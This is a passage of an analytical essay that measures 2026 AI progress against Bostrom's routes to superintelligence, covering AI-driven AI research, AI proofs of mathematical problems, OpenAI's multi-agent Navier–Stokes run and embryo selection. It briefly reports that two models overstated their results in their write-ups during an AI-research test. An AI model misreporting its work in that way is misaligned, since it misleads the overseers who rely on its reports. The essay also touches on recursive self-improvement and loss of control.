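A 30% acceleration is the low end of what METR thought plausible for Anthropic. The difference was not statistically significant, but about half a year of data can hardly rule out a modest speed-up. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

The report also shows how much still depended on people. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but between April and September, the share of code changes that staff handed over entirely to an agent rose only from 7.5% to 11.9%. People also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs had gone wrong. Argon solved about half of an internal set of research problems.

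Google's leaders have since sounded more enthusiastic. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that advances in recursive self-improvement had quickened the pace of its models (*Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, Mint, 2026). He also said Google would keep human oversight of the process because of concerns about losing control (*Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, Mathur, 2026).

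Kavukcuoglu may have been describing newer models, since one of those he discussed, Neon, came out only in November. "Recursive self-improvement" (RSI) can also mean two things. Kavukcuoglu used it for AI systems that help people build the next system. Others reserve it for a system that designs its successor without human help. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had the stricter meaning in mind when he said in an October interview that "we are pretty far from the end state of RSI", according to Big Technology's summary, *Far from RSI?* In the same interview he agreed that agents already help researchers build models. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was more optimistic that month and said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

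For the months up to September, the October report deserves more weight than Pichai's remark because it rests on test results and a survey of 12 senior staff. Neither the report nor the remark shows an intelligence explosion. Pichai also mentioned a constraint that cleverness can't quickly remove. He said the whole industry is short of computing power because its current supply depends on decisions it made two years ago.

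### Proving theorems and inventing methods

An intelligence explosion would eventually need AI systems that can invent new methods as well as write code for the methods people choose. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether models could invent a way of training AI as good as a recent human one they had not seen, using thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are poor evidence of whether they can invent one.

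AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies of agents working on research questions whose answers were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that the main remaining obstacle was deciding what the results showed, rather than running the experiments.

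Mathematics looks completely different. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in early December 2026, a writer called djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record for a full year was four, so the recent pace is

(32 × 2) ÷ 4 = 16

times the previous best. Early in the year, the mathematician Terence Tao had described AI as "knocking off the easiest of the problems" in a long list that few people had worked on. That description no longer fits, because the problems in djbinder's ranking are the ones mathematicians care about most. Nor did the AI systems mainly find counterexamples, which can be easier than finding proofs. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past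 decade.

These results make it hard to argue that AI systems cannot have original ideas. The more likely explanation for their weaker record in AI research is that mathematics provides much better feedback. A famous conjecture is already a precise question, and a computer can check a formal proof step by step. Thousands of failed attempts matter little if one succeeds. Someone looking for a better training method has to decide which question to ask, pay for each experiment and judge whether a small gain is real or due to luck. The newsletter Import AI confidently predicts that AI will keep making huge improvements in engineering but concedes that there is little evidence yet of the insights that change how a whole field works.

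Bostrom's equation doesn't capture this difference well because it has one number for intelligence and one for recalcitrance. In 2026, AI systems advanced very quickly on problems with checkable answers and much more slowly on open-ended ones, and AI research includes both. The loop could speed up sharply if developers found reliable ways to check research ideas automatically. Otherwise, the open-ended work would hold back the rest, however fast AI systems became at coding and mathematics.

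### Measured against Bostrom's definition

In 2014, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The best models of December 2026 already do so in some of them. Hardly any mathematician could match their recent record on famous problems, and nobody writes working software as fast as they do.

Current AI models do not meet the requirement of breadth. AI research is clearly a domain of interest, and the models in Epoch AI's test fell far short of a method that people had already invented. Those models were no longer the newest by December, so the latest ones may do better. But Google's staff still chose the research directions and diagnosed the failed training runs, which they would not have needed to do if the system greatly exceeded human researchers. METR also found that AI mostly assisted researchers at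 Anthropic, whose internal models were ahead of its public ones.

Today's models do not meet the weaker standard of speed superintelligence either, because they are much faster than humans at only part of what a human mind can do. Many agents working together could in principle still qualify as a collective superintelligence.

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is at least as strict, since it covers all the intellectual activities of any human. Current systems come closest to meeting Good's 1959 condition. They already help to design better machines at Anthropic and Google, though none has yet been shown to do so without people.

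## Groups, networks and teams of AI agents

Bostrom's fifth path improves how people work together without changing their individual minds. According to *SRG 4*, he thinks a large network of people could become superintelligent through better communication, well-aligned incentives, fewer bureaucratic failures and better ways of pooling information. He considers the internet as a whole a candidate for this.

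### Science, prediction markets and the internet

Science relies on all of these. A journal lets researchers build on the work of people they have never met. Anonymous peer review lets a junior scientist criticize a senior one without fear of revenge. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how the invention works, so inventors profit from revealing what they might otherwise keep secret.

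Prediction markets combine many people's opinions into one number. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event is 80% likely will buy at 60 cents, which pushes the price up, while people who know little have a reason to stay out. In 2015 Anna Dreber and colleagues had psychologists trade on whether published experiments would give the same result when repeated. The final prices correctly predicted 71% of the 41 results, compared with 58% for a survey of the participants beforehand. The difference is only about five experiments, so it could be luck. Markets also need questions with clear answers. A commenter under AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* points out that nobody knows how to get a market to design a nuclear plant.

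The internet has made sending a message almost free, but reading one takes as long as ever. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, PhilGoetz argued that the total number of papers read in a field grows only in proportion to its number of researchers. Researchers mostly read a few papers that others have already cited, so the number of widely read researchers grows much more slowly than the field.

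### When groups beat their members

AI Impacts lists experiments since 1924 in which groups mostly outperformed individuals. In the oldest, people estimated an object's weight, and the average of their guesses was more accurate than individual guesses. Averages work because errors cancel out. If each guess is typically off by 10 kilograms and the errors are independent, the average of 100 guesses is off by about

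10 ÷ √100 = 1 kilogram

But if the errors have a correlation of 0.3 because the same thing misled everyone, the average is off by about 5.5 kilograms, and adding another million people would hardly improve it.

Groups also do well when a right answer is easy to recognize. In a 1932 study, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. Some of that advantage needs no teamwork. If each person has a 30% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of four people solves it is

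1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

Group members also rejected wrong suggestions, usually ones that someone else had proposed. But larger groups don't always do better. In a 1952 study of problems like Twenty Questions, pairs beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues found that groups who did well at one kind of task tended to do well at others. A group's performance depended more on how well its members coordinated than on their average or highest intelligence. This supports Bostrom's idea that organization is worth improving in its own right, though we may not learn much about companies or sciences from small groups working for a few hours.

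Adding AI to a group doesn't reliably help. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better and to hurt when the AI was better. In a 2025 experiment with 776 Procter & Gamble employees, one person with AI developed product ideas about as well as a pair without it. Both studies used much weaker models than today's. If the pattern in the first study still holds, adding a person to a capable AI will hurt more often as models improve.

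Checking AI output is becoming a bottleneck too. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev (not the geneticist) and Bernal Neira (2026) cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. They also had groups of agents work on optimization and physical science, and estimate that they would need months to review a few weeks' output.

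### What to compare a group with

Bostrom has treated groups in two ways. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he ruled out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences. They can do things no individual can, but they do worse than a person in many areas. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. Katja Grace makes a similar point about speed in *Superintelligence 5*. An employee of the retailer Target can try to stop a thief at once, but rethinking the company's procedures takes months.

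In his 2014 book, Bostrom instead counts groups as possible superintelligences and measures them against the collectives of the early twenty-first century. He accepts that today's humanity could look close to superintelligent by the standards of the last ice age.

One reader objected that this is a different concept from Bostrom's general definition, which compares a system with individual humans. If the threshold depends on the kind of entity and the date, it is hard to see why crossing it should matter. Another reader replied that Bostrom was mainly worried about a system that could overpower everyone else. Walmart and South Korea have more general problem-solving power than any person, but neither is likely to leave all its rivals behind. A further comment was that the usual arguments for an intelligence explosion don't depend on the system being software, so anyone who expects one in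 AI but not in companies has to explain the difference.

The objection is a good one, and it also applies to the word "radical". Every large engineering firm is radically intelligent compared with one person, so the label is useless by that standard. Hardly any group would qualify if the comparison were with the best existing groups. Calling a group radically intelligent therefore means little unless the speaker also says which groups it surpasses, at what date and on how wide a range of tasks.

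### The Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026 OpenAI used roughly 10,000 AI agents to prove that, under the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, a smooth outside force can drive a fluid from rest to infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the time from launch to solution as about 88 hours:

10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours

A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that many hours. The agents' true total is probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents to the problem partway through. An agent-hour is also very different from a human hour, because the agents produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words) in total, or roughly 110,000 words per agent-hour.

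OpenAI has described how it divided the work at the top level:

1. It gave separate groups different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof that the flow always stays smooth and others for a proof that it can break down. Agents could send messages within their own group.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem in about 50 hours, showing that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down with no outside force.
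3. Staff then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
4. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The winning group received this guidance.
5. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

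How the 10,000 agents divided the proof among themselves is unknown. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) notes that OpenAI's papers describe no method.

Estimates of the cost differ partly because they cover different things. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports OpenAI's figure of $15 million for a customer attempting something similar. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, gets the same number by pricing the 300 billion tokens the agents used across every problem they tried. At that rate, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

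### The dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year on related problems with help from Claude and Codex. The day before OpenAI's announcement, they published a proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run only after hearing of their progress. He also says the company twice asked him to drop Alpöge as co-author, according to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

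OpenAI agrees that a rumor prompted the run. It acknowledges that the pair were first on the forced Euler problem but says that neither its staff nor its agents saw their work before publication. In its announcement, OpenAI conceded that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that, according to OpenAI, an investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts.

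Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, but its Euler proof did not. The similarity is weak evidence of copying because both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

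The rumor may have been valuable even if nobody at OpenAI saw any of the pair's work, because it suggested that AI could now solve famous problems. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumor of a flaw can be enough for someone's agents to find it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) asks whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. If they decide that they can't, or that even talking about progress is risky, they will share less, and science will lose some of the openness that collective work depends on.

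### Collective or individual ability

OpenAI has not published a comparison that separates the agents' teamwork from their individual ability. It could have run 10,000 copies of the same model that couldn't communicate, or 10,000 copies of an older model that could.

A silent crowd might have succeeded. If each agent working alone had a one-in-5,000 chance of finding the proof, and the chances were independent, 10,000 agents would succeed with a probability of

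1 − (1 − 1/5,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

The agents didn't talk much. They sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, or about three per agent per hour and one for every 48,000 tokens of work.

Smaller teams have also done remarkable mathematics. The Euler proof took only about 5,000 agent-hours. In August, an Anthropic model with about 60 subagents proved that more than 66% of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis satisfy it, up from about 42%. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that it wrote about 31 million tokens, roughly one four-thousandth of the Navier–Stokes total.

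The best evidence for collective ability is that the agents pooled ideas, and the winning group had help from the others' results. But OpenAI's staff directed that pooling, chose the problem and decided when to concentrate on it. Most likely, a much better model made the proof possible and the large group sped it up. A single agent working around the clock at the same rate would have needed about 100 years.

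The run does not meet Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence, because it concerned one field. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to be more capable than large organizations of people across a very broad range of tasks. The agents arguably reached that level, but only on this one problem.

### What copied agents change

Bostrom thought networks and organizations were already improving gradually. Human organizations change slowly because they have to recruit people, train them and persuade them to adopt new habits. AI agents avoid much of that delay because a company can copy them like any other software. When a better version of OpenAI's model became available during the run, the company switched its agents to it, whereas no employer can make its whole human staff more capable in the middle of a project. This difference helps explain why a group of agents might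 improve explosively even though a human organization such as Walmart has not.

Large teams should also become cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued for six years, a $6.5 million run would cost about $1,600.

Coordination has improved less dependably. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws and found 266. Agents working separately found 21, using about a quarter as many tokens. But roughly half of the flaws the team found were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. Excluding those, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token.

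Teams did much worse when success depended on listening to one another. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and distributed the facts so that those known to all four favored the wrong one. Groups using the best model chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups using other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

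Copied agents also tend to make the same choices and mistakes, as copies of an uploaded person would. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their version of a project the same name. This tendency may be why OpenAI pushed its groups toward different approaches.

Having many agents also does not help if they ignore one another. *Superminds Test* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that the agents together did no better than individual leading models on hard reasoning problems. Most posts received no reply.

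*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that more powerful AI will come from richer societies of people and agents rather than from one giant mind. So far, the evidence supports this mainly for work that can be split into parts and whose answers are easy to check. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that, in general, groups of agents help only if the gains from specialization and parallel work exceed the overhead of coordination.

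For that kind of work, copied agents have already made the fifth path much faster than Bostrom expected, but most of the speed comes from the AI. In 2014, a reader commenting on *SRG 4* suggested that a team of humans with ever better AI would have no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI, not the people. Organizations of only people are still improving gradually.

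## How fast each method could move, compared with ordinary technological progress

Bostrom defines a technological revolution as a dramatic change that a new technology brings about relatively quickly. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, lists farming, movable-type printing, the atomic bomb and the internet as examples.

"Relatively quickly" covers a wide range, and a method of raising intelligence could take 50 years and still count as a revolution. Farming took thousands of years to spread around the world. The Reformation, which depended on cheap printing, began about 70 years after Gutenberg's press. The internet reached ordinary homes about 25 years after its first link in 1969, and the atomic bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission.

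The early effects of a revolution can also be misleading. According to Bostrom's summary *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), farming at first left people worse fed, and denser populations sped up invention only later. Bostrom adds in *Technological revolutions* (2007) that such changes reshape culture and perhaps human nature, which makes them hard to judge in advance.

### The doubling time of the world economy

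Economic growth is one measure of ordinary technological progress, because it combines the effects of all useful inventions. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom estimates that the world economy has doubled roughly every 20 years since the Industrial Revolution, which means growth of about 3.5% a year. His figures for the twentieth century, when output grew about 38-fold, give nearly the same answer:

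100 ÷ log₂ 38 ≈ 19 years

Part of that growth came from having more people. Output per person doubled only about every 31 years.

Growth has sped up sharply at least twice. Bostrom opens his 2014 book with estimates by the economist Robin Hanson, who put the doubling time at 224,000 years for hunter-gatherers, 909 years for farmers and 6.3 years for industrial society. Today's economy doubles more slowly than that because Hanson treats it as a mixture of farming and industry. The change from farming to industry made growth about 144 times as fast. Another jump of that size would give a doubling time of

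6.3 years ÷ 144 ≈ 16 days

At that rate the economy would grow several million-fold in a year, which is hard to imagine for anything that depends on crops or factories. Bostrom says it is also hard to imagine without minds much faster than biological ones. But he puts little weight on the pattern, because it consists of only two jumps and the oldest estimate depends on guesses about prehistoric populations.

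Neither jump required better brains. In Bostrom's account, farming sped up growth because larger populations had more ideas, and ideas spread more easily in denser populations. This is closer to his path of better-organized groups than to enhancing individuals.

### Cycle times

The methods differ most in how long people must wait before they can build on a result. The times in the table are rough, and several assume that researchers first solve open problems.

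| Method | One cycle of improvement | Wait before the result can do research | Main limits on adoption | Can the result improve the method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better nutrition and schooling | Years | About 20 years for young children | Money; gains shrink once deficiencies are gone | Slightly |
| Drugs | About a decade for a new drug | Hours | Small benefits, licensing | Slightly |
| One round of embryo selection | About 25 years per generation | About 26 years from conception | IVF, law, public opinion | Yes, after growing up |
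| Repeated selection in the laboratory | About six months per round | About 26 years from the last round | Unsolved biology, law | Yes, after growing up |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Years per device | Months, for surgery and training | Surgical risk, no proven gain in reasoning | Not so far |
| Whole brain emulation | Minutes or hours per copy, but years for a new scan | Almost none | Missing neuroscience, computers | Yes |
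| Artificial intelligence | A few months per model | Almost none | Computing power, trust, regulation | Yes, already in part |
| Human organizations | Years | Almost none | Habits and incentives | Yes, slowly |

A fast development cycle is useful only if each new version improves on the last. A company could release a new implant every month without making anyone better at reasoning.

A laboratory could complete a round of repeated selection in six months, but it would have to wait about 26 years to find out whether the resulting person was a good scientist. Better geneticists might shorten the laboratory work, but children would take just as long to grow up. Even if every generation greatly improved the method, there would be only about four generations in a century, while the world economy would double five times.

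### A child conceived in December 2026

Suppose that a couple uses embryo selection in December 2026. Their child is born around September 2027 and turns 25 in September 2052, at about the earliest age when most scientists finish their training. If the world economy kept doubling every 20 years, it would by then be

2^(25.7 ÷ 20) ≈ 2.4

times its present size. An AI company that released one model every four months would have released about 77.

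Forecasts that Bostrom made or cited put advanced AI before 2052. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) presents a case that superhuman AI will arrive within the first third of this century, by the time the child would be about six. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050.

Repeated selection would take longer still. The median forecast for the first birth from a laboratory-made egg or sperm is 2033. If a laboratory could start eleven six-month rounds that year, which is an optimistic assumption, it would finish around 2039, and the child would turn 25 in about 2064.

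The effect on society would come later again. Suppose that, from 2027, 10% of all babies gained seven IQ points from selection. By 2072, about half of all people aged 25 to 65 would have been born after selection began, so the average for that age group would rise by

0.5 × 0.10 × 7 = 0.35 points

Raw test scores rose by about that much every 14 months during the Flynn effect. The number of people with very high scores would rise by a larger proportion.

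Adoption could speed up if more people come to approve of embryo selection. According to *iterated embryo selection*, surveys found that only 13% to 28% of people approve of selecting embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with attitudes to IVF, which became much more favorable after the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in 1978. The comparison may be too hopeful, because IVF gave infertile couples a healthy baby within a year, while parents who select for intelligence might wait a decade or more for a small benefit and could never be sure that selection caused it.

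### Steady work and a sudden last step

In his 2009 Edge essay, Bostrom thought that brain-based approaches were more certain to succeed eventually. Researchers could proceed by "piecemeal reverse-engineering" of the one system already known to have general intelligence. In 2014 he wrote that whole brain emulation would need very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". Such progress gives some warning, because outsiders can see microscopes getting faster and brain maps getting larger. Embryo selection also gives some warning, because larger genetic studies gradually produce better scores.

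In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argued that reaching human-level AI looked much harder than getting from there to superintelligence. After decades of slow progress, the final stage might therefore take "days rather than years". He warned against predicting AI's progress from the history of other technologies. His 2014 book compares AI to a train that may rush straight through "Humanville Station", the point where it matches human intelligence.

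The image is based on the idea that human ability matters a great deal to people but is not a natural stopping point for a machine, because copies of the machine can start work on its successor.

So far, almost the reverse of Bostrom's contrast has happened. AI developers have made much of their progress by training larger models on more data with existing techniques, while emulation still depends on neuroscience that nobody has worked out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) came closer, predicting a "soft takeoff" in which many parts of society would adjust to a series of small advances in AI, though it did not rule out a sudden one.

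Steady progress toward human-level AI does not refute Bostrom, because his claim about speed concerns what happens after AI reaches that level. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is evidence of acceleration, but on a scale of months and years. It is also unclear when AI should count as having reached human level. AI systems passed human experts at chess decades ago, have recently done so in much of mathematics, and still trail them in open-ended research. If other fields follow one at a time, there may be no single point at which AI reaches human level overall. The change could still feel abrupt within a field, as it has for mathematicians in 2026.

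The slow biological methods could also make the fast one, machine intelligence, arrive sooner. Bostrom expects smarter people to make faster progress in computer science, so that machines overtake them earlier.

### Gradual development with a radical result

A change can be too slow for anyone to notice and still transform human life. By Bostrom's figures, the human population grew from about 5 million at the beginning of farming to about 200 million by the year 1. It doubled every 1,500 years, growing about 5% a century, which few people could have noticed. By the end of that period, there were cities and empires.

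Repeated embryo selection could work the same way without a sudden jump. If its eleven rounds were ordinary human generations, reaching Bostrom's 2009 threshold would take 275 years. Each generation would be only moderately cleverer than its parents, but the last would be far outside today's human range.

Slow change may also meet less resistance. Bostrom borrows the term "creeping normalcy" from the geographer Jared Diamond, who used it for harmful trends that people accept because each step is small, though they would have reacted strongly if the same change had come all at once. People would have more time to object to gradual enhancement, but there might be no obvious moment to do so.

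Bostrom thinks that slow methods will probably succeed eventually. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where the sand falls determines which corner fills first, but the whole box fills if the pouring continues. On this view, funding one method over another mainly changes when each one succeeds.

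The conjecture could fail for technologies that are too complex to build by trial and error and whose parts nobody can test separately. An embryo with a thousand genetic changes nearly fits that description, since nobody can test the adult mind in advance, whereas developers can test a changed AI model within days. How fast a method moves may therefore depend as much on how easy it is to test as on how fast the underlying technology advances.

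### Kurzweil's smooth curve

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that technology as a whole is already on a smooth path to radical change. He plotted progress in computing, communications and biotechnology and found that each grew exponentially, typically doubling every couple of years. He extended the curves to project a singularity around 2045. Bostrom points out that this version is more gradual than Vinge's, because technology in general keeps accelerating rather than a single machine transforming the world almost overnight.

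Bostrom doubts that the trends will last for four decades. He also objects that Kurzweil chose fast-moving fields and neglected the many slower ones. The choice makes an enormous difference over the 40 years from 2005 to 2045:

- doubling every 2 years: 2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000 times
- doubling every 20 years: 2² = 4 times

Bostrom's last criticism is that if progress were steadily exponential, it would have to be far faster now than in the past. Even with a doubling time of 20 years, the pace in 2005 should have been about 64 times that of 1885. But the historian of technology Vaclav Smil considers the 1880s the most innovative decade in history. Engineers then built the first public power stations, the first practical petrol cars and the modern steam turbine.

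The objection about slower fields is the most convincing. Computers have kept improving quickly since 2005, but world economic growth has stayed at roughly 3% a year. Even a millionfold drop in the price of chips does not make a haircut or a house much cheaper.

The argument from the 1880s is weaker, because nobody has a unit for counting innovation and Smil's ranking is a judgment. Kurzweil could reply that each doubling in a computer's performance may add only as much practical benefit as the one before. That would explain why life does not seem to change 64 times as fast, but it would also mean his curves don't measure how fast life changes.

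Bostrom also notes that the predicted date of the singularity has kept receding. In 1965, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. In 1993, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence before 2023, and in 2005, Kurzweil chose 2045. The predicted date thus moved 45 years later over 40 years, though Kurzweil kept 2045 in his 2024 book. Bostrom suggests that forecasters like dates about 20 years away because they are close enough to attract attention but leave time for unknown breakthroughs. He adds that the failure of early predictions does not mean AI is impossible.

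### People and institutions as the slow part

Kurzweil's critics can also accept that AI is improving very fast and still expect society to change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of this change will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on AI's capabilities.

Kapoor and his co-authors chart the debate by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable system and its effects. Many AI executives take only the power seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Kapoor and his co-authors think some of the industry's harshest critics share that assumption, since they concentrate on slowing the technology. Other people see the obstacles clearly but want to keep existing professions and rules as they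 are. STABL's founders want to take both the power and the obstacles seriously.

Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. If finding a drug took four years and testing it took eight, instant discovery would cut the total from 12 years to eight, and so would halving the testing time. They therefore treat slow trials as a problem to work on, for instance by asking what hinders the testing of drugs in computer simulations.

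Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, that in fields where mistakes endanger people, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. They call even electricity and the internet "normal" technologies. Factories likewise took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around electric motors.

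This argument applies to some methods much more than to others. Even with government support, embryo selection would have to wait for children to grow up, and regulators and public opinion could delay it further. Implants for healthy people would need long trials, as drugs do, but a mathematical proof would not. An AI company can also use a new model in its own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it, so AI self-improvement could move much faster than changes in the wider economy.

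For this reason, Bostrom and STABL's founders are partly talking about different things. Bostrom's "days rather than years" refers to the rise in a machine's intelligence, while their argument concerns its effects on society. A superintelligence could in principle exist for some time before most people's lives changed much, but they disagree about how long that could last. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to quickly develop any technology people can now foresee. To do so, it would have to persuade people to change their institutions, or work without those institutions by running its own laboratories and factories. Nobody has seen a system do either on a large scale, so the history of electricity is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

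Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the same mismatch in speed could create dangers as well as delays. If AI accelerates technological change, governments will have less time to deal with new weapons, the rights of digital beings and the danger that whoever controls a superintelligence will seize power.

Governments can sometimes act fast. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recalls that in 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its two most capable models. The company disabled them for every customer within hours. The article cites this to show how far institutions have fallen behind AI, but the episode also shows that a government can stop the use of a model much faster than it can adapt to it, at least when the company complies.

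## Objections to radical enhancement that spare the gradual kind

Many objections to enhancement, such as that a drug damages the liver, apply to small gains as much as to large ones. Other objections apply only when a change is very large or very fast, and Nicholas Agar has developed the best-known of these. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014) places him between bioconservatives, who distrust enhancement in general, and transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human limits.

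In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar argues that many familiar objections to enhancement are really objections to too much of it. He judges an improvement to a child's abilities by how far it goes, and sees no difference in principle between making it through genes and making it through schooling.

### Agar's argument

Agar first made his case in *Humanity's End* (2010) and refined it in the later book, which McBain (2014), in *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"*, summarizes chapter by chapter. The argument runs roughly as follows:

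1. Radical enhancement would change how people value a wide range of their own experiences, beliefs and achievements. Agar calls this a transformative change.
2. People deciding whether to undergo it should judge by the human values they hold now, not by the values they would have afterward.
3. Much of what they value now consists of "internal goods", which a person can get only from the activity itself. These goods increase with ability up to a point and then decline.
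4. Radical enhancement would take people past that point and weaken their ties to their past, their families and their projects. Moderate enhancement need not do either.
5. It is therefore prudent to refuse radical enhancement, though moderate enhancement is often worth having.

In chess, prize money is an external good because a player could get money in other ways, while the pleasure of seeing a combination after years of practice is internal to the game. The computer Deep Blue could evaluate 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone with that ability on a brain chip would win more games, but Agar thinks they would miss what Kasparov gained from developing his talent.

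It is not obvious why internal goods should start to decline near the top of the human range. Agar argues that people have less reason to value experiences they can't imagine. Anyone who has kicked a ball can imagine a little of what the footballer Lionel Messi experiences, but nobody can imagine being a player far beyond Messi. This shows that people can't tell how good such an experience would be, not that it would be poor. In a review also called *Truly Human Enhancement*, a critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that descendants so brilliant that our hardest problems bored them could presumably find harder ones.

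Agar's argument about personal ties is stronger. *Humanity's End* describes a ten-year-old called Johnny who loves model airplanes and has a crush on Mandy. Thirty years later he probably cares about neither. An adult whose intelligence grew by as much again might similarly lose interest in a marriage or a cause. The philosopher Mark Walker asked Agar whether children should therefore take a "Peter Pan Pill" to stop their development at ten. Agar said no, because children know that childhood is temporary, while adults build their lives around commitments they expect to last. But that difference depends partly on what people expect, and if adults routinely went on developing, they would know to plan for it.

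### Bostrom's comparison with growing up

Bostrom had already answered much of this in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. Growing up changes a person enormously and removes some abilities, such as learning a new language without an accent, yet nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up. He argues that if people normally went on to become posthuman, we would see failing to do so as a misfortune.

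He accepts that some changes would destroy the person who underwent them. If an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs turned into the composer Joseph Haydn, he would lose his memories, goals and personality. Bloggs would be gone, however good Haydn's life was. Someone becoming posthuman could keep all these things, and Bostrom lists the conditions under which the same person would most clearly survive:

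- The change adds or improves abilities without sacrificing old ones, which the person can still use from time to time.
- It happens gradually, and the person freely chooses each step.
- The person keeps their old memories, many basic desires and many relationships.
- The change fits the person's own life story.

Bostrom doesn't insist on every condition, because he thinks enhancement should not have to meet a stricter standard than emigration or religious conversion. But his list favors slow change over fast, even if both reach the same level.

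In Bostrom's own story of step-by-step change, the main character, while still within the human range, stops spending weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends and finds new friends with more serious interests. Bostrom presents this as an improvement, but it is also a small case of the loss Agar fears, caused by moderate enhancement. Such losses probably grow with the size of the enhancement instead of starting at a threshold.

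Bostrom expects posthumans to keep most of their commitments and carry out their projects better than before. Agar replies that being able to do something is different from caring about it. Adults can stack blocks better than children, but they rarely want to. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a man whose deepest commitment is to a wife who wants him to stay human. He claims only that becoming posthuman *could* be good for most people.

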